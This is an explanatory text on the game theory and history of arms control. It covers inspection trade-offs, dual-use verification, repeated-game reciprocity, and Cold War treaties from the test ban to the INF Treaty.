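If neither words nor gestures are enough, a state can let its rival inspect it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states seldom do this. In their basic model, one state could arm in secret and the other monitors it. In each period, secret arming succeeds with probability λ, and success reveals it. If it does not succeed, the monitor detects it with probability τ. The chance that secret arming is exposed in a given period is therefore λ + τ(1 − λ), or 55% if λ is 10% and τ is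 50%.

Ignoring discounting, a deal can hold if this chance, multiplied by the value the deal creates for the two states, is at least as large as the expected gain from arming minus the cost of arming. This is a fuller version of *q*F ≥ T − R, in which the penalty is losing the benefits of the deal.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection had no side effects, the two states could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. Under perfect monitoring, the monitoring state would learn of any cheating at once and would be no worse off militarily than without a deal. Neither state would need to trust the other, and it would not matter whether either was aggressive.

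Inspectors, though, learn about more than the weapons they came to check. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or arm than keep to the deal. If deterring cheating requires more inspection than that limit allows, no deal is possible, even between two states that both want one.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had suspended its programmes to build nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had concealed the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, Iraq's leader, and inspectors needed to search palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspections thorough enough to clear Iraq would therefore have made a coup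 easier. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. If Coe and Vaynman are right, resistance to inspection is a poor test of a government's preferences, because an innocent state may have good reasons to refuse.

A state may also refuse inspections because it is weak. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed them partly because they might reveal that stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The First Lord worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", since France was relying on Britain's promise to help defend it.

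Better-designed inspections can sometimes ease the problem. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, which were mobile and so hard to track by satellite. American officials eventually realised they could not accept such inspections themselves. They instead proposed access to a single production facility for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving the facility without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership had concluded that its military's objections to inspection had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting Soviet power.

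Coe and Vaynman observe that the arms races in their three settings, Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War, make up almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. That figure measures how large these races were, but not how much of the arming the trade-off caused. They also assume in their model that arming is only a costly way of getting a better settlement, so some limit would always leave both sides better off. This assumption rules out deadlock, which Wagner advised analysts to consider first.

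### Weapons that look like something else

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 technologies with which states have armed themselves, considering how easily an observer can tell each one's military uses from its civilian ones and how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian versions look alike, and looking closely reveals more secrets when the technology is widely used.

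| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles (long-range missiles from about 1970) | Agreements with limited inspection or none (warships, aircraft) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreements with intrusive inspection (nuclear technology) | "Dead zone" (cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites from about 1970) |

States can reach agreements on dual-use technology, as the nuclear case shows. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so only inspectors on site can tell which it is doing. But nuclear plants are largely separate from the rest of a country's industry and armed forces, so inspectors learn little there about its tanks or aircraft. Many states have therefore accepted international inspections.

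By contrast, it became harder to tell what satellites were for. In the 1960s they had few uses, and American intelligence could readily identify the purpose of Soviet ones. By the late 1970s, when the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock with it to sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to include the American Space Shuttle. The Reagan administration later concluded that inspections close enough to settle such questions would expose too much about American military and civilian systems. Three rounds of talks failed. Vaynman and Volpe find only one arms control agreement among all the cases they place in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

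It is easier to classify a technology than to show that it caused an agreement. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but did agree on limits in the early 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellite surveillance. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on changes in the rockets, because military missiles had moved into silos while space launchers had grown larger and stayed on open pads. Surveillance and rockets changed over the same few years, and either change would have made cheating easier to spot, so this case doesn't let us tell which mattered more.

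Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone, because military and civilian systems will look alike and both will be widespread. They suggest that states regulate how they use such technologies instead of which ones they possess, although a violation would then be discovered only after the damage was done. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more hopeful about state projects to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. They argue that such a project would be separate from the wider economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. The two predictions are compatible, since one concerns military AI in general and the other a single, very large project. But the second holds only if inspectors can tell such a project from a large commercial one.

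## Can repeated dealings sustain restraint, and did they between the United States and the Soviet Union?

A state with prisoner's dilemma preferences may hold back if it expects to face the same rival again, because the rival can punish cheating by arming in later rounds. How well this works depends on how much the state cares about those rounds and how soon the rival would notice the cheating.

### How patient a state must be

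Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and both follow a rule called grim trigger, under which each side shows restraint until the other arms, then arms in every later round. A payoff in the next round is worth δ times as much to A as the same payoff now, and a payoff two rounds away is worth δ² times as much. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1, and is low if A's government is impatient or thinks the rivalry may soon end. Political scientists call the weight of later rounds the shadow of the future.

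If A never arms, it gets R in every round, which is worth R + δR + δ²R + ..., or R/(1 − δ). If A arms now, it gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good for A if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and so

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, δ must be at least 1/2. S does not appear in the condition because the state that cheats first never receives it.

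If cheating stays hidden for *k* rounds, A collects T each round until the punishment starts. The same steps then give δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is harder to satisfy.

| Rounds before B responds | Lowest discount factor that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

If each round is a year and δ is 0.9, the threat deters A if B would discover cheating within six years, but not if discovery would take seven. Better surveillance can therefore make up for impatience by shortening the time B needs to discover cheating.

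Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives a matching condition in continuous time and shows that lopsided deals are harder to enforce. If a treaty gives A 3.5 per round and B 2.5, instead of 3 each, A needs a discount factor of only 0.25 but B needs 0.75, because B gives up less by cheating.

The threat does not work in deadlock. If P is greater than R, the right side of the condition is greater than 1, so no government can be patient enough to meet it. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, patience makes restraint possible but not certain, since arming in every round remains an equilibrium.

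A known end date also undermines restraint. Neither side can punish cheating in the last round, so both arm then. Since both will arm in the last round anyway, threatening to do so can't deter cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (2000) points out that players who don't know when the game will end still have a reason to cooperate. Rival states are usually in that position.

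### Tit for tat

Grim trigger would be a dangerous policy for a real government, because a single mistake would end cooperation for good. In 1980 Axelrod looked for better rules by inviting game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against one another. He received 14 entries and added a program that moved at random. Each pair played 200 rounds. Anatol Rapoport's tit for tat, the simplest entry, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

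According to Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010), in *Reciprocity in International Studies*, the eight programs in the first tournament that were never the first to defect, except perhaps in the last few moves, took the top eight places. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, this time without a fixed number of rounds. It drew 62 entrants, who knew which program had won and why. Tit for tat won again. A more lenient rule, tit for two tats, retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a rival that defects every other round can exploit it for ever. It would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it, but it came 24th in the second.

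*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) reports that tit for tat came first again when the surviving Fortran programs were rerun. It is less clear what this result means. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed the first tournament and found that tit for tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the payoffs and how the winner was chosen. For example, tit for tat never finishes a match ahead of its opponent, so it would have done badly if Axelrod had counted matches won instead of total points.

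### Misread moves

Axelrod's programs always had accurate information about each other's moves. Suppose instead that A and B both play tit for tat, but A wrongly concludes in round 1 that B has armed.

| Round | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restrains | Restrains, but A believes it armed |
| 2 | Arms | Restrains |
| 3 | Restrains | Arms |
| 4 | Arms | Restrains |

The two states then take turns punishing each other, and each gets an average of 2.5 per round instead of 3. Each believes it is only retaliating. If B now misreads one of A's restrained rounds as arming, both will arm every round until one of them makes another mistake.

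Game theorists have proposed two main repairs to tit for tat. "Generous" tit for tat sometimes cooperates after the other side defects, and "contrite" tit for tat does not retaliate when it is punished for its own defection. Crescenzi and colleagues describe a 1995 test in which Axelrod and Jianzhong Wu entered both against the 63 programs from the second tournament and reversed 1% of all moves at random. Generous tit for tat did best at that error rate, and contrite tit for tat did better when errors were more common.

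The errors in that test were slips, in which a player did something it had not intended. Contrition works for slips because a government can find out that its own officers exceeded their orders. It does not help when a rival misreads a satellite photograph, because the government photographed does not know that it appears to have cheated. Generosity seems more useful for arms control, where much of the trouble comes from poor intelligence, although it lets a cheat get away with more.

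Axelrod and the political scientist Robert Keohane believed that this kind of misunderstanding helped end the détente of the 1970s, the period of easier relations between the superpowers. In their account, Washington and Moscow each concluded that the other was exploiting its restraint.

### Bargaining by example

A state that wants to slow a race without a treaty can hold back first and see what its rival does. In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, Downs and Rocke call this tacit bargaining, in which a state tries to influence its rival's choices through its own actions, with little use of diplomacy. They cite a 1985 proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin. The United States would temporarily halve its nuclear forces by sending half its missile submarines to the Antarctic, piling 20 metres of earth over half its Minuteman silos and mothballing half its bombers. The cuts would become permanent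 if the Soviet Union followed within six weeks.

Downs and Rocke simulated such gestures against three kinds of rival. If both sides have been adding 10 missiles a year and A stops, a rival that reciprocates fully adds none the next year, a cautious one goes halfway and adds 5, and a deadlock rival still adds 10. The best of the seven strategies they tried for A depended on how likely A thought each kind of rival was.

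A could learn a great deal from one year's response if it had good intelligence, but with poor intelligence it might take the cautious rival's 5 missiles for bad faith, even though the rival has just halved its programme. According to Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff's *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, Downs and Rocke concluded in their 1990 book that large gestures are likely to succeed when the rival probably does not have deadlock preferences, there is little noise, and the leader making the gesture takes a long view. Many rivalries don't meet these conditions, and a government often can't tell whether its rival has deadlock preferences until after it has made the gesture.

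### From Osgood's proposal to the test ban

The psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed a more patient version in 1962, called "graduated reciprocation in tension reduction", or GRIT. One side announces a series of conciliatory steps and carries them out whatever the immediate response, hoping that the other side's distrust will gradually fade. Because GRIT continues after a rebuff, when tit for tat would stop, it suits a frightened rival, but an ambitious one can exploit its concessions.

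President Kennedy's speech of 10 June 1963, known as the "Strategy of Peace", is the usual example. He announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and that talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow. Eight weeks later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in 1967 that the strategy had worked, because the Soviet Union matched the American steps in proportion, at least for a while.

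However, the speech was not pure GRIT, because Kennedy pledged not to test in the atmosphere only as long as other states did not either, which is closer to tit for tat. Before he spoke, the governments had also already agreed to hold the Moscow talks, so the speech can't have caused them.

Both sides gave up atmospheric testing, which was easy to detect. As Fearon notes, either could tell if the other had resumed and could then do the same. The two governments had spent six years arguing over a ban on all tests, which would have required inspectors on the ground to check for underground explosions. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, compared inspectors to a mouse in a room with a piece of cheese and did not believe American assurances that they would not spy.

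A prisoner's dilemma with quick detection fits best. The superpowers had observed an informal moratorium on nuclear testing since 1958, but the Soviet Union broke it in 1961 with a large series of atmospheric tests. The United States knew at once but was unprepared, and took nearly eight months to begin its own atmospheric series. The delay in the formula is therefore the time until a state can retaliate, not just the time until it detects the violation. After signing the 1963 treaty, the United States kept facilities ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly. Both superpowers continued testing underground for more than 25 years, which suggests that neither wanted to stop developing weapons.

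### What satellites could count

In May 1972 the superpowers signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A five-year interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers.

The Soviet Union still refused to admit inspectors, but it accepted monitoring by satellite, which the treaty called "national technical means". Satellites could be used to count silos and spot large radars, but not to tell how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreements did not limit that number. Both sides fitted their missiles with several warheads each, so their arsenals kept growing under the freeze.

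This pattern of restraint where cheating would be visible and competition elsewhere again fits the prisoner's dilemma, but the agreements permitted the extra warheads, so adding them was not cheating. A better test is the large radar that American satellites found in 1983 near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty prohibited it. A stag hunt player would not break a limit that its rival was keeping, so the violation is evidence of prisoner's dilemma preferences, although the Soviet military may have chosen the site to save money.

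The United States protested for years but stayed in the treaty, whereas grim trigger would have required it to end cooperation permanently. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States would have lost more than it gained by giving up the whole treaty over one unfinished radar. But a rival that expects such patience may be tempted to try small violations.

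### Inspectors, and then no inspectors

The INF Treaty of 1987 went further by abolishing a whole class of weapons, ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. The bargain was less lopsided than it looks, because American missiles in Europe could reach Soviet territory within minutes, while the Soviet ones could not reach most of the United States. Inspectors watched the destruction and were stationed permanently outside one missile plant in each country.

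The United States had proposed abolishing these missiles in 1981. The Soviet Union refused, and it walked out of the talks in late 1983 when the first American missiles arrived in Europe. An observer in 1983 might reasonably have concluded that the game was deadlock. By 1987 the Soviet government had accepted much the same offer, so either its preferences had changed or it had been holding out for better terms.

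After 1987, the treaty looks like a prisoner's dilemma that inspection made manageable. The right to inspect ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. If the accusation was right, Russia cheated after inspections ended and the United States then withdrew, as the prisoner's dilemma predicts. But by then Russia had different neighbours from the Soviet Union and a different government, which had come to regret the treaty.

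The withdrawals of 1991 are harder to fit into that game. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Eight days later Gorbachev announced similar measures. There was no treaty and no inspection. Each side could see the other's bombers come off alert, but neither could check how many warheads the other had stored or dismantled.

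A prisoner's dilemma player would not give up weapons first on those terms. The stag hunt fits better, because in that game a visible first move by one side gives the other a reason to follow. Harmony may fit better still, because Washington had little further use for its short-range weapons in Europe and might have withdrawn many of them even without a Soviet response. It was also worried that scattered Soviet warheads might end up in the wrong hands, since hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August and the Soviet Union was breaking up.

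Gorbachev had less success with his own earlier gesture, a unilateral halt to nuclear tests that he announced in July 1985 and extended several times. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987.

### Did the superpowers reciprocate?

Writers tend to choose memorable cases, so individual cases can't show whether reciprocity was the rule. Political scientists have therefore turned to events data, which consist of thousands of reported acts and statements scored by how friendly or hostile they were.

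Goldstein and Freeman's *Three-Way Street* (1990) used three such data sets to study relations between the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to the late 1980s. Its method, vector autoregression, predicts each country's behaviour towards the others from the past behaviour of all three. If past American behaviour towards the Soviet Union improves the prediction of Soviet behaviour towards the United States, that is evidence of reciprocity.

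Goldstein and Freeman found reciprocity between each pair of countries among the United States, the Soviet Union and China. They also found strong inertia, meaning that each country tended to keep treating the others as it had before. None of the three became friendlier after hostile treatment. Only relations between the Soviet Union and China responded to what a third country did, becoming more hostile when either drew closer to the United States. Goldstein and Freeman also examined six conciliatory initiatives, including Nixon's visit to China in 1972 and Gorbachev's test moratorium, and described the overall course of relations as "two steps forward, one step back".

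In simulations by Schneider and colleagues, the most effective strategy was a version of GRIT in which cooperation steadily increased. They were right to find this unsurprising, because if a model already contains reciprocity, more friendliness from one side will produce more from the other.

Other studies have found weaker effects. Sheen Rajmaira and Michael Ward (1990) found that relations returned to a normal level of friendliness after a crisis, but they found no short-term reciprocity. *Testing Alternative Models of Reciprocity Against Interaction During the Cold War* (Patchen and Bogumil 1995) compared three definitions of reciprocity. The most successful one, in which a country adjusts to the gap between its own past behaviour and its rival's, received only limited support. *The Limits of Reciprocity* (Lebovic 2003) examined how much hostility each superpower would let pass without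 retaliating. Both let some hostile acts go, and the United States tolerated more, which resembles generous tit for tat.

On balance, the evidence favours some reciprocity in how the superpowers treated each other, but it is much less informative about arms. Events data score angry speeches and missile deployments on the same scale, so they could show reciprocity between two governments that matched each other's tone for years while building whatever weapons they liked. Reciprocity also cannot distinguish the stag hunt from the prisoner's dilemma, because a patient player of either game may answer restraint with restraint. Only evidence about what the leaders wanted can distinguish them, such as their private papers or surveys of each superpower's preferences.

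### What else might explain the restraint

Schneider and colleagues used 504 months of data from 1948 to 1989 to test three explanations for the improvement in Soviet behaviour towards the United States: Gorbachev's arrival as leader in March 1985, his unilateral gestures, and American pressure.

Soviet behaviour improved by about 35 points when Gorbachev took over, on a scale whose monthly totals ran from roughly −600 to 200. No other change of Soviet leader had a lasting effect. Soviet behaviour did not improve further in the months when Gorbachev made unilateral gestures. American behaviour did not become significantly more hostile when Reagan took office, because the main downturn had come under Carter. Throughout the period, when American behaviour was 100 points friendlier in a given month, Soviet behaviour tended to be about 24 points friendlier in the same month.

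The result for Gorbachev is less decisive than it looks. The test picks up any lasting change that began around March 1985, whatever caused it, and a starting date of December 1984 fits almost as well. It also measures each gesture's effect only in the month it was announced. If the gestures built trust slowly, as Osgood intended, that trust would show up in the test as an effect of Gorbachev's arrival.

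Economic strain is one possible cause of the change that appears to come from the new leader. Trachtenberg's *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* discusses the work of Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, who see economic decline as a main reason for the Soviet retreat. A heavier burden of arms can change the game. If the payoffs start as a deadlock, with T = 4, P = 3, R = 2 and S = 1, and rising costs take 1.5 off both T and P, the order becomes T > R > P > S, a prisoner's dilemma. A discount factor of 1/2 is then enough to sustain restraint. The timing is a weakness of this explanation, because the CIA had described a deteriorating Soviet economy since the mid-1970s, a decade before Soviet policy changed. Strain may have made a change attractive without determining when a leader would act on it.

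Secure retaliatory forces offer another explanation. Once each side had submarine missiles that could survive a first strike, extra weapons gave an attacker less advantage and falling somewhat behind was less dangerous. T therefore falls and S rises, so a state needs less patience and less trust to hold back. This helps explain why both governments could accept limits in 1972, but not why deep cuts had to wait until 1987, well over a decade after both had acquired such forces.

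These explanations concern what each side stood to gain from restraint, so reciprocity could still have been how each held the other to it. But they make it hard to credit tit for tat with ending the arms race.

### Arguing over the terms

If expecting to deal with each other far into the future leads states to show restraint, it is puzzling that the United States and the Soviet Union, which expected to be rivals for decades, took so long to agree on any. Fearon argues that states must first agree on one of many possible deals, and then enforce it.

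In his model, two states can choose between a deal that favours the first and a deal that favours the second, and both prefer either deal to none. Each holds out for the deal it prefers until one gives way, and both bear the costs of the race in the meantime. Once they agree, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Patience makes the second stage easier and the first stage harder. A government that cares about the distant future has more to gain from terms that will last for decades and loses less by waiting another year. In one of Fearon's examples, winning the argument is worth 20% of what a state loses by going without a deal. If both states discount the future by 10% a year, the expected delay is one year. By the same formula, it is two years at 5% and ten years at 1%. These figures come from the model's slowest equilibrium, and Fearon accepts that states able to offer any compromise,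 not just one of two deals, might settle sooner.

The model also implies a bias in the historical record. Governments that expect a deal to be unenforceable don't bargain seriously over it, so historians mostly study negotiations in which cheating was a manageable problem. At SALT, the hardest arguments were about which missiles to count and how many each side could have. The prospect of cheating may have prevented other negotiations from starting, so the talks that did take place don't show that cheating rarely matters. The same concern may lead states to agree only to modest limits that they know they can enforce. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that the superpowers' agreements had not greatly changed what either side built.

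Valuing the future more can delay a treaty, and it can also encourage war. In a model by the political scientist Dustin Tingley, the more a state values the future, the more reason it has to fight now if it expects its bargaining position to weaken.

Fearon's argument matters most for judging whether an arms race is a deadlock. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials in the 1950s had deadlock preferences, meaning that they favored an unlimited arms race over any agreement they could imagine reaching with Moscow. Fearon reads the same evidence differently. In June 1955 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". On Fearon's reading, Dulles knew that the race was costly but expected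 the Soviet Union to give way first.

One memorandum isn't enough to establish what a whole administration wanted, and Evangelista's reading may be right for the military chiefs, who did not regard the race as costly. A government with deadlock preferences would reject any mutual limit, while one holding out for better terms would accept a limit if it got them. Because both reject the current offer, an analyst can tell them apart only by knowing what terms each would have accepted, which governments try to hide during negotiations.

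## Can a prisoner's dilemma be turned into a stag hunt?

Repeated play can sustain restraint without changing the payoffs in any single round, but governments can also try to change those payoffs. A fairly small change can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but only if it affects the right payoff.

### Which payoffs matter

In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium if T falls below 3 or R rises above 4. Changing S or P alone can't achieve this, because neither affects what a state gets when its rival restrains.

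| Change | New order | Game |
|---|---|---|
| T falls to 2.5 | R > T > P > S | Stag hunt |
| R rises to 5 | R > T > P > S | Stag hunt |
| S rises to 1.5 | T > R > P > S | Prisoner's dilemma |
| S rises to 2.5 | T > R > S > P | Chicken |
| P falls to 1.5 | T > R > P > S | Prisoner's dilemma |
| P falls to 0.5 | T > R > S > P | Chicken |
| T falls to 2.5 and S rises to 2.2 | R > T > S > P | Harmony |

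*On Phase Transitions to Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2009) describes the same three ways out of the dilemma, using taxes on each strategy to change the payoffs. One leads directly to harmony, one to the stag hunt, where everyone may still end up defecting, and one to "snowdrift", another name for chicken. Chicken is a doubtful improvement, since it is a contest over who will yield. Jervis points out that making war more damaging encourages cooperation but can also push two states into chicken.

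Smaller changes in S and P can still help. With T at 2.5, a state needs to be 2/3 sure that its rival will show restraint before restraint is worth the risk. Raising S from 1 to 1.5 lowers this threshold to 1/2, and raising it to 1.9 lowers it to 1/6. Even if the game remains a prisoner's dilemma, lowering P to 1.5 helps when the states play it repeatedly, because the lowest discount factor that sustains restraint under grim trigger falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

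Jervis illustrates the effect of raising S with a 1970s proposal to guarantee white residents of Rhodesia a fair price for their property if they left. He argues that the guarantee would have made them more likely to stay, because nobody would have had to rush to sell before everyone else did. He calls their situation a prisoner's dilemma, but he also assumes that each would stay if most of the others did. That makes it a stag hunt, so raising S could be enough to keep them there.

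### One measure, several payoffs

Real measures rarely change only one payoff. Slantchev (2005), in *The Security Dilemma*, models the naval race between Britain and Germany with invented figures. Each country has $10 billion if neither builds a new fleet. A fleet costs $3 billion, and a country that builds alone can extract concessions worth $5 billion from the other. This gives T = 12, R = 10, P = 7 and S = 5, a prisoner's dilemma.

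Suppose better coastal defences reduce the concessions to $2 billion. T falls to 9 and S rises to 8, so the game becomes harmony. Reducing the concessions never produces a stag hunt, because the lone builder gains exactly what the other country loses. If the builder gained $2 billion but the other country still lost $5 billion, T would be 9 and S would be 5, making the game a stag hunt. In this model, then, the game is a stag hunt only if a fleet costs more than a country could gain from an unarmed rival, but less than it would lose if only its rival were armed.

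That combination is plausible. Jervis lists several reasons why a state may gain little from exploiting a rival. The state may be unable to turn a lead in weapons into territory, or the territory may lack raw materials, cost too much to garrison or contain people who are hard to assimilate. Aggression also makes other states suspicious, as Bismarck found when he wanted their help in preserving the status quo after 1871. These limits on the conqueror's gains do little to reduce the harm to the conquered state.

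### Measures for each payoff

Defences mainly raise S. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does instead of arming at the first ambiguous sign of danger. Jervis contrasts Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, as an island, could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear and still stop it. Austria had strong neighbours on all sides and would already have been in grave danger by then.

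A state may even want to raise its rival's S. Around 1960, some American analysts argued that both superpowers would be better off if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack. The Soviet government would then have less to fear from holding back. But the United States would lose some of its ability to coerce the Soviet Union, which might also feel freer to act against American interests.

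Secure retaliatory forces raise S and lower T, as they did for the superpowers. Jervis thought missile submarines especially suitable because they are of little use for finding and destroying the other side's missile submarines. Each side could therefore decide how many it needed without having to match its rival. In 1978 he put the cost of deterring a direct attack on the United States at less than 1% of the country's gross national product.

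A state can also lower its own T to reassure its rival. Oye mentions buying defensive weapons instead of offensive ones, and publicising an agreement so that breaking it is more embarrassing. He warns that such steps can leave a state more exposed. A country that lets its uncompetitive industries close, for example, gives others good reason to believe it is committed to free trade, but it suffers more if they put up tariffs.

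Shared economic benefits raise R. Jervis gives the example of Ethiopia, which asked for a guarantee that a neighbouring territory, now Djibouti, would not join a hostile alliance after independence. A spokesman for the territory replied that the railway between them was already the best guarantee, because the territory could not do without the revenue it provided. But trade helps only if arming would end it. If trade worth 2 continues whatever the two states do, it adds 2 to T as well as to R, and the temptation to arm remains. Jervis's own reservation is that the benefits of trade are rarely large enough to prevent war. The United States was Japan's most important trading partner before the Second World War, yet the two countries still fought. Each side can also threaten to end large benefits in order to win concessions from the other, as President de Gaulle of France did with his partners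 when he threatened to break up the Common Market.

Splitting a large concession into small steps reduces what a state can gain by cheating at any one time. Oye's example is a deal to exchange $30 billion for a billion barrels of oil, which the two sides could divide into a series of payments and deliveries. Suppose two states divide an arms limit into ten steps, each with a tenth of the original payoffs. A state that cheats at the first step gains 0.1, but loses 0.9 if its rival then arms for the remaining nine steps. At the last step, however, cheating still gains 0.1, and the rival has no later step in which to retaliate. Expecting this, the states could also cheat at the step before, and so on back to the first. A penalty slightly above 0.1 would prevent this, whereas the undivided deal needs a penalty above 1.

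Oye treats payoffs as one of three conditions for cooperation, along with the shadow of the future and the number of players. He argues that cooperation in repeated games is more likely if the gap between R and P is large and the gap between T and S is small. Splitting a deal into steps works mainly through the shadow of the future, because it creates later rounds when cheating can be punished. Oye adds that repetition helps only if one round doesn't greatly change the payoffs in the next. Annual military budgets roughly meet this condition, but a surprise attack does not.

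Governments act on the payoffs they believe they face, so persuasion can matter as well. According to Oye, American negotiators at the SALT talks tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction, in which each side is deterred because it can't escape retaliation. A government that accepts that logic sees less value in a lead in missiles, even though the missiles have not changed.

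### A penalty of 2 on lone arming

Suppose that a state that arms while its rival restrains always pays a penalty worth 2. T falls from 4 to 2, and the original prisoner's dilemma becomes:

| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A arms** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 2 by arming, so it restrains. If B arms, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by arming, so it arms. The game now has the two equilibria of a stag hunt, although it is a borderline case because T and P are equal. A should restrain if it is at least 50% sure that B will.

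With these payoffs, the trust threshold for any penalty F above 1 is 1/F. A penalty of 1.1 is enough to change the game, but A must then be 91% sure that B will cooperate. A penalty of 1.5 lowers the threshold to 67%, and a penalty of 4 lowers it to 25%. So a penalty just large enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt makes little practical difference.

A penalty on arming in all circumstances would work better. If both states also lost 2 when both armed, P would fall to 0 and the game would become harmony. But this would punish a state for arming in response to an armed rival, which governments have generally regarded as legitimate self-defence.

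### Limits

A penalty deters a state only if the state believes someone will impose it. If A thinks the chance of this is 3 in 4, the penalty it expects falls from 2 to 1.5, and its trust threshold rises from 50% to 67%.

Slantchev's example is the League of Nations, whose members were supposed to respond together to aggression. When Japan conquered Manchuria and Italy conquered Abyssinia (Ethiopia), most governments agreed that this was wrong, but few would risk their own well-being to help the victims. Slantchev argues that a threat from many states with conflicting interests is less credible than one from the state whose interests are at stake. The same seems true of arms control. A rival has an obvious reason to respond to cheating that endangers it, while distant states may prefer to keep trading with the cheat.

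Protecting one side can also threaten the other. Jervis says the best situation is one in which a state would suffer little from being cheated but a great deal from a lasting breakdown of cooperation. A state that would suffer little from either can exploit others with less fear of the consequences. For example, a working shield against nuclear missiles would free its owner from the fear of retaliation while leaving its rival's cities exposed. The owner's S would rise, but so would its T, and its rival's S would fall.

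Even fortifications can have this effect. Jervis cites Churchill's report of a remark by the German foreign minister in 1936. Once Germany had fortified its western border, the minister said, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could not enter German territory and would change their foreign policies. These fixed defences made it safer for Germany to threaten its eastern neighbours.

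A stag hunt still has a bad equilibrium, mutual defection. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) calls it "risk-dominant", meaning that defecting is the better bet for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect. This is true only when the trust threshold is above 1/2. With the paper's values of R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, that requires T to be between 2 and 3. If T is below 2, cooperating is the better bet, and if it is above 3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

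If two states have been racing under a prisoner's dilemma, both are already armed when the penalty of 2 comes into force. Each gets 2 and would get only 1 by disarming alone. The penalty makes mutual restraint stable, but it gives neither state a reason to disarm first. They still need an agreement or a visible first step to change what each expects of the other.

A further change in the payoffs can remove the bad equilibrium. *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (2025) calls the stag hunt a "stepping stone" between the prisoner's dilemma and harmony. In its model, full cooperation and full defection are both stable when the players' interests are only weakly aligned, but stronger alignment makes full defection unstable. Jervis similarly says that each side gains twice from cooperation if it also values the other's well-being. The original prisoner's dilemma would become harmony only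 once each state valued its rival's payoff more than half as much as its own, which is a lot to expect of two states in an arms race.

### Why deadlock is harder to change

In deadlock, with T = 4, P = 3, R = 2 and S = 1, a penalty on lone arming can make mutual restraint stable, but both states would still prefer mutual arming. A penalty of 2.5 lowers T to 1.5, so a state whose rival restrains does better by restraining too. But mutual restraint gives each state 2, while mutual arming gives each 3, so neither would agree to set up the penalty. If someone else imposed it, both could avoid it by arming together.

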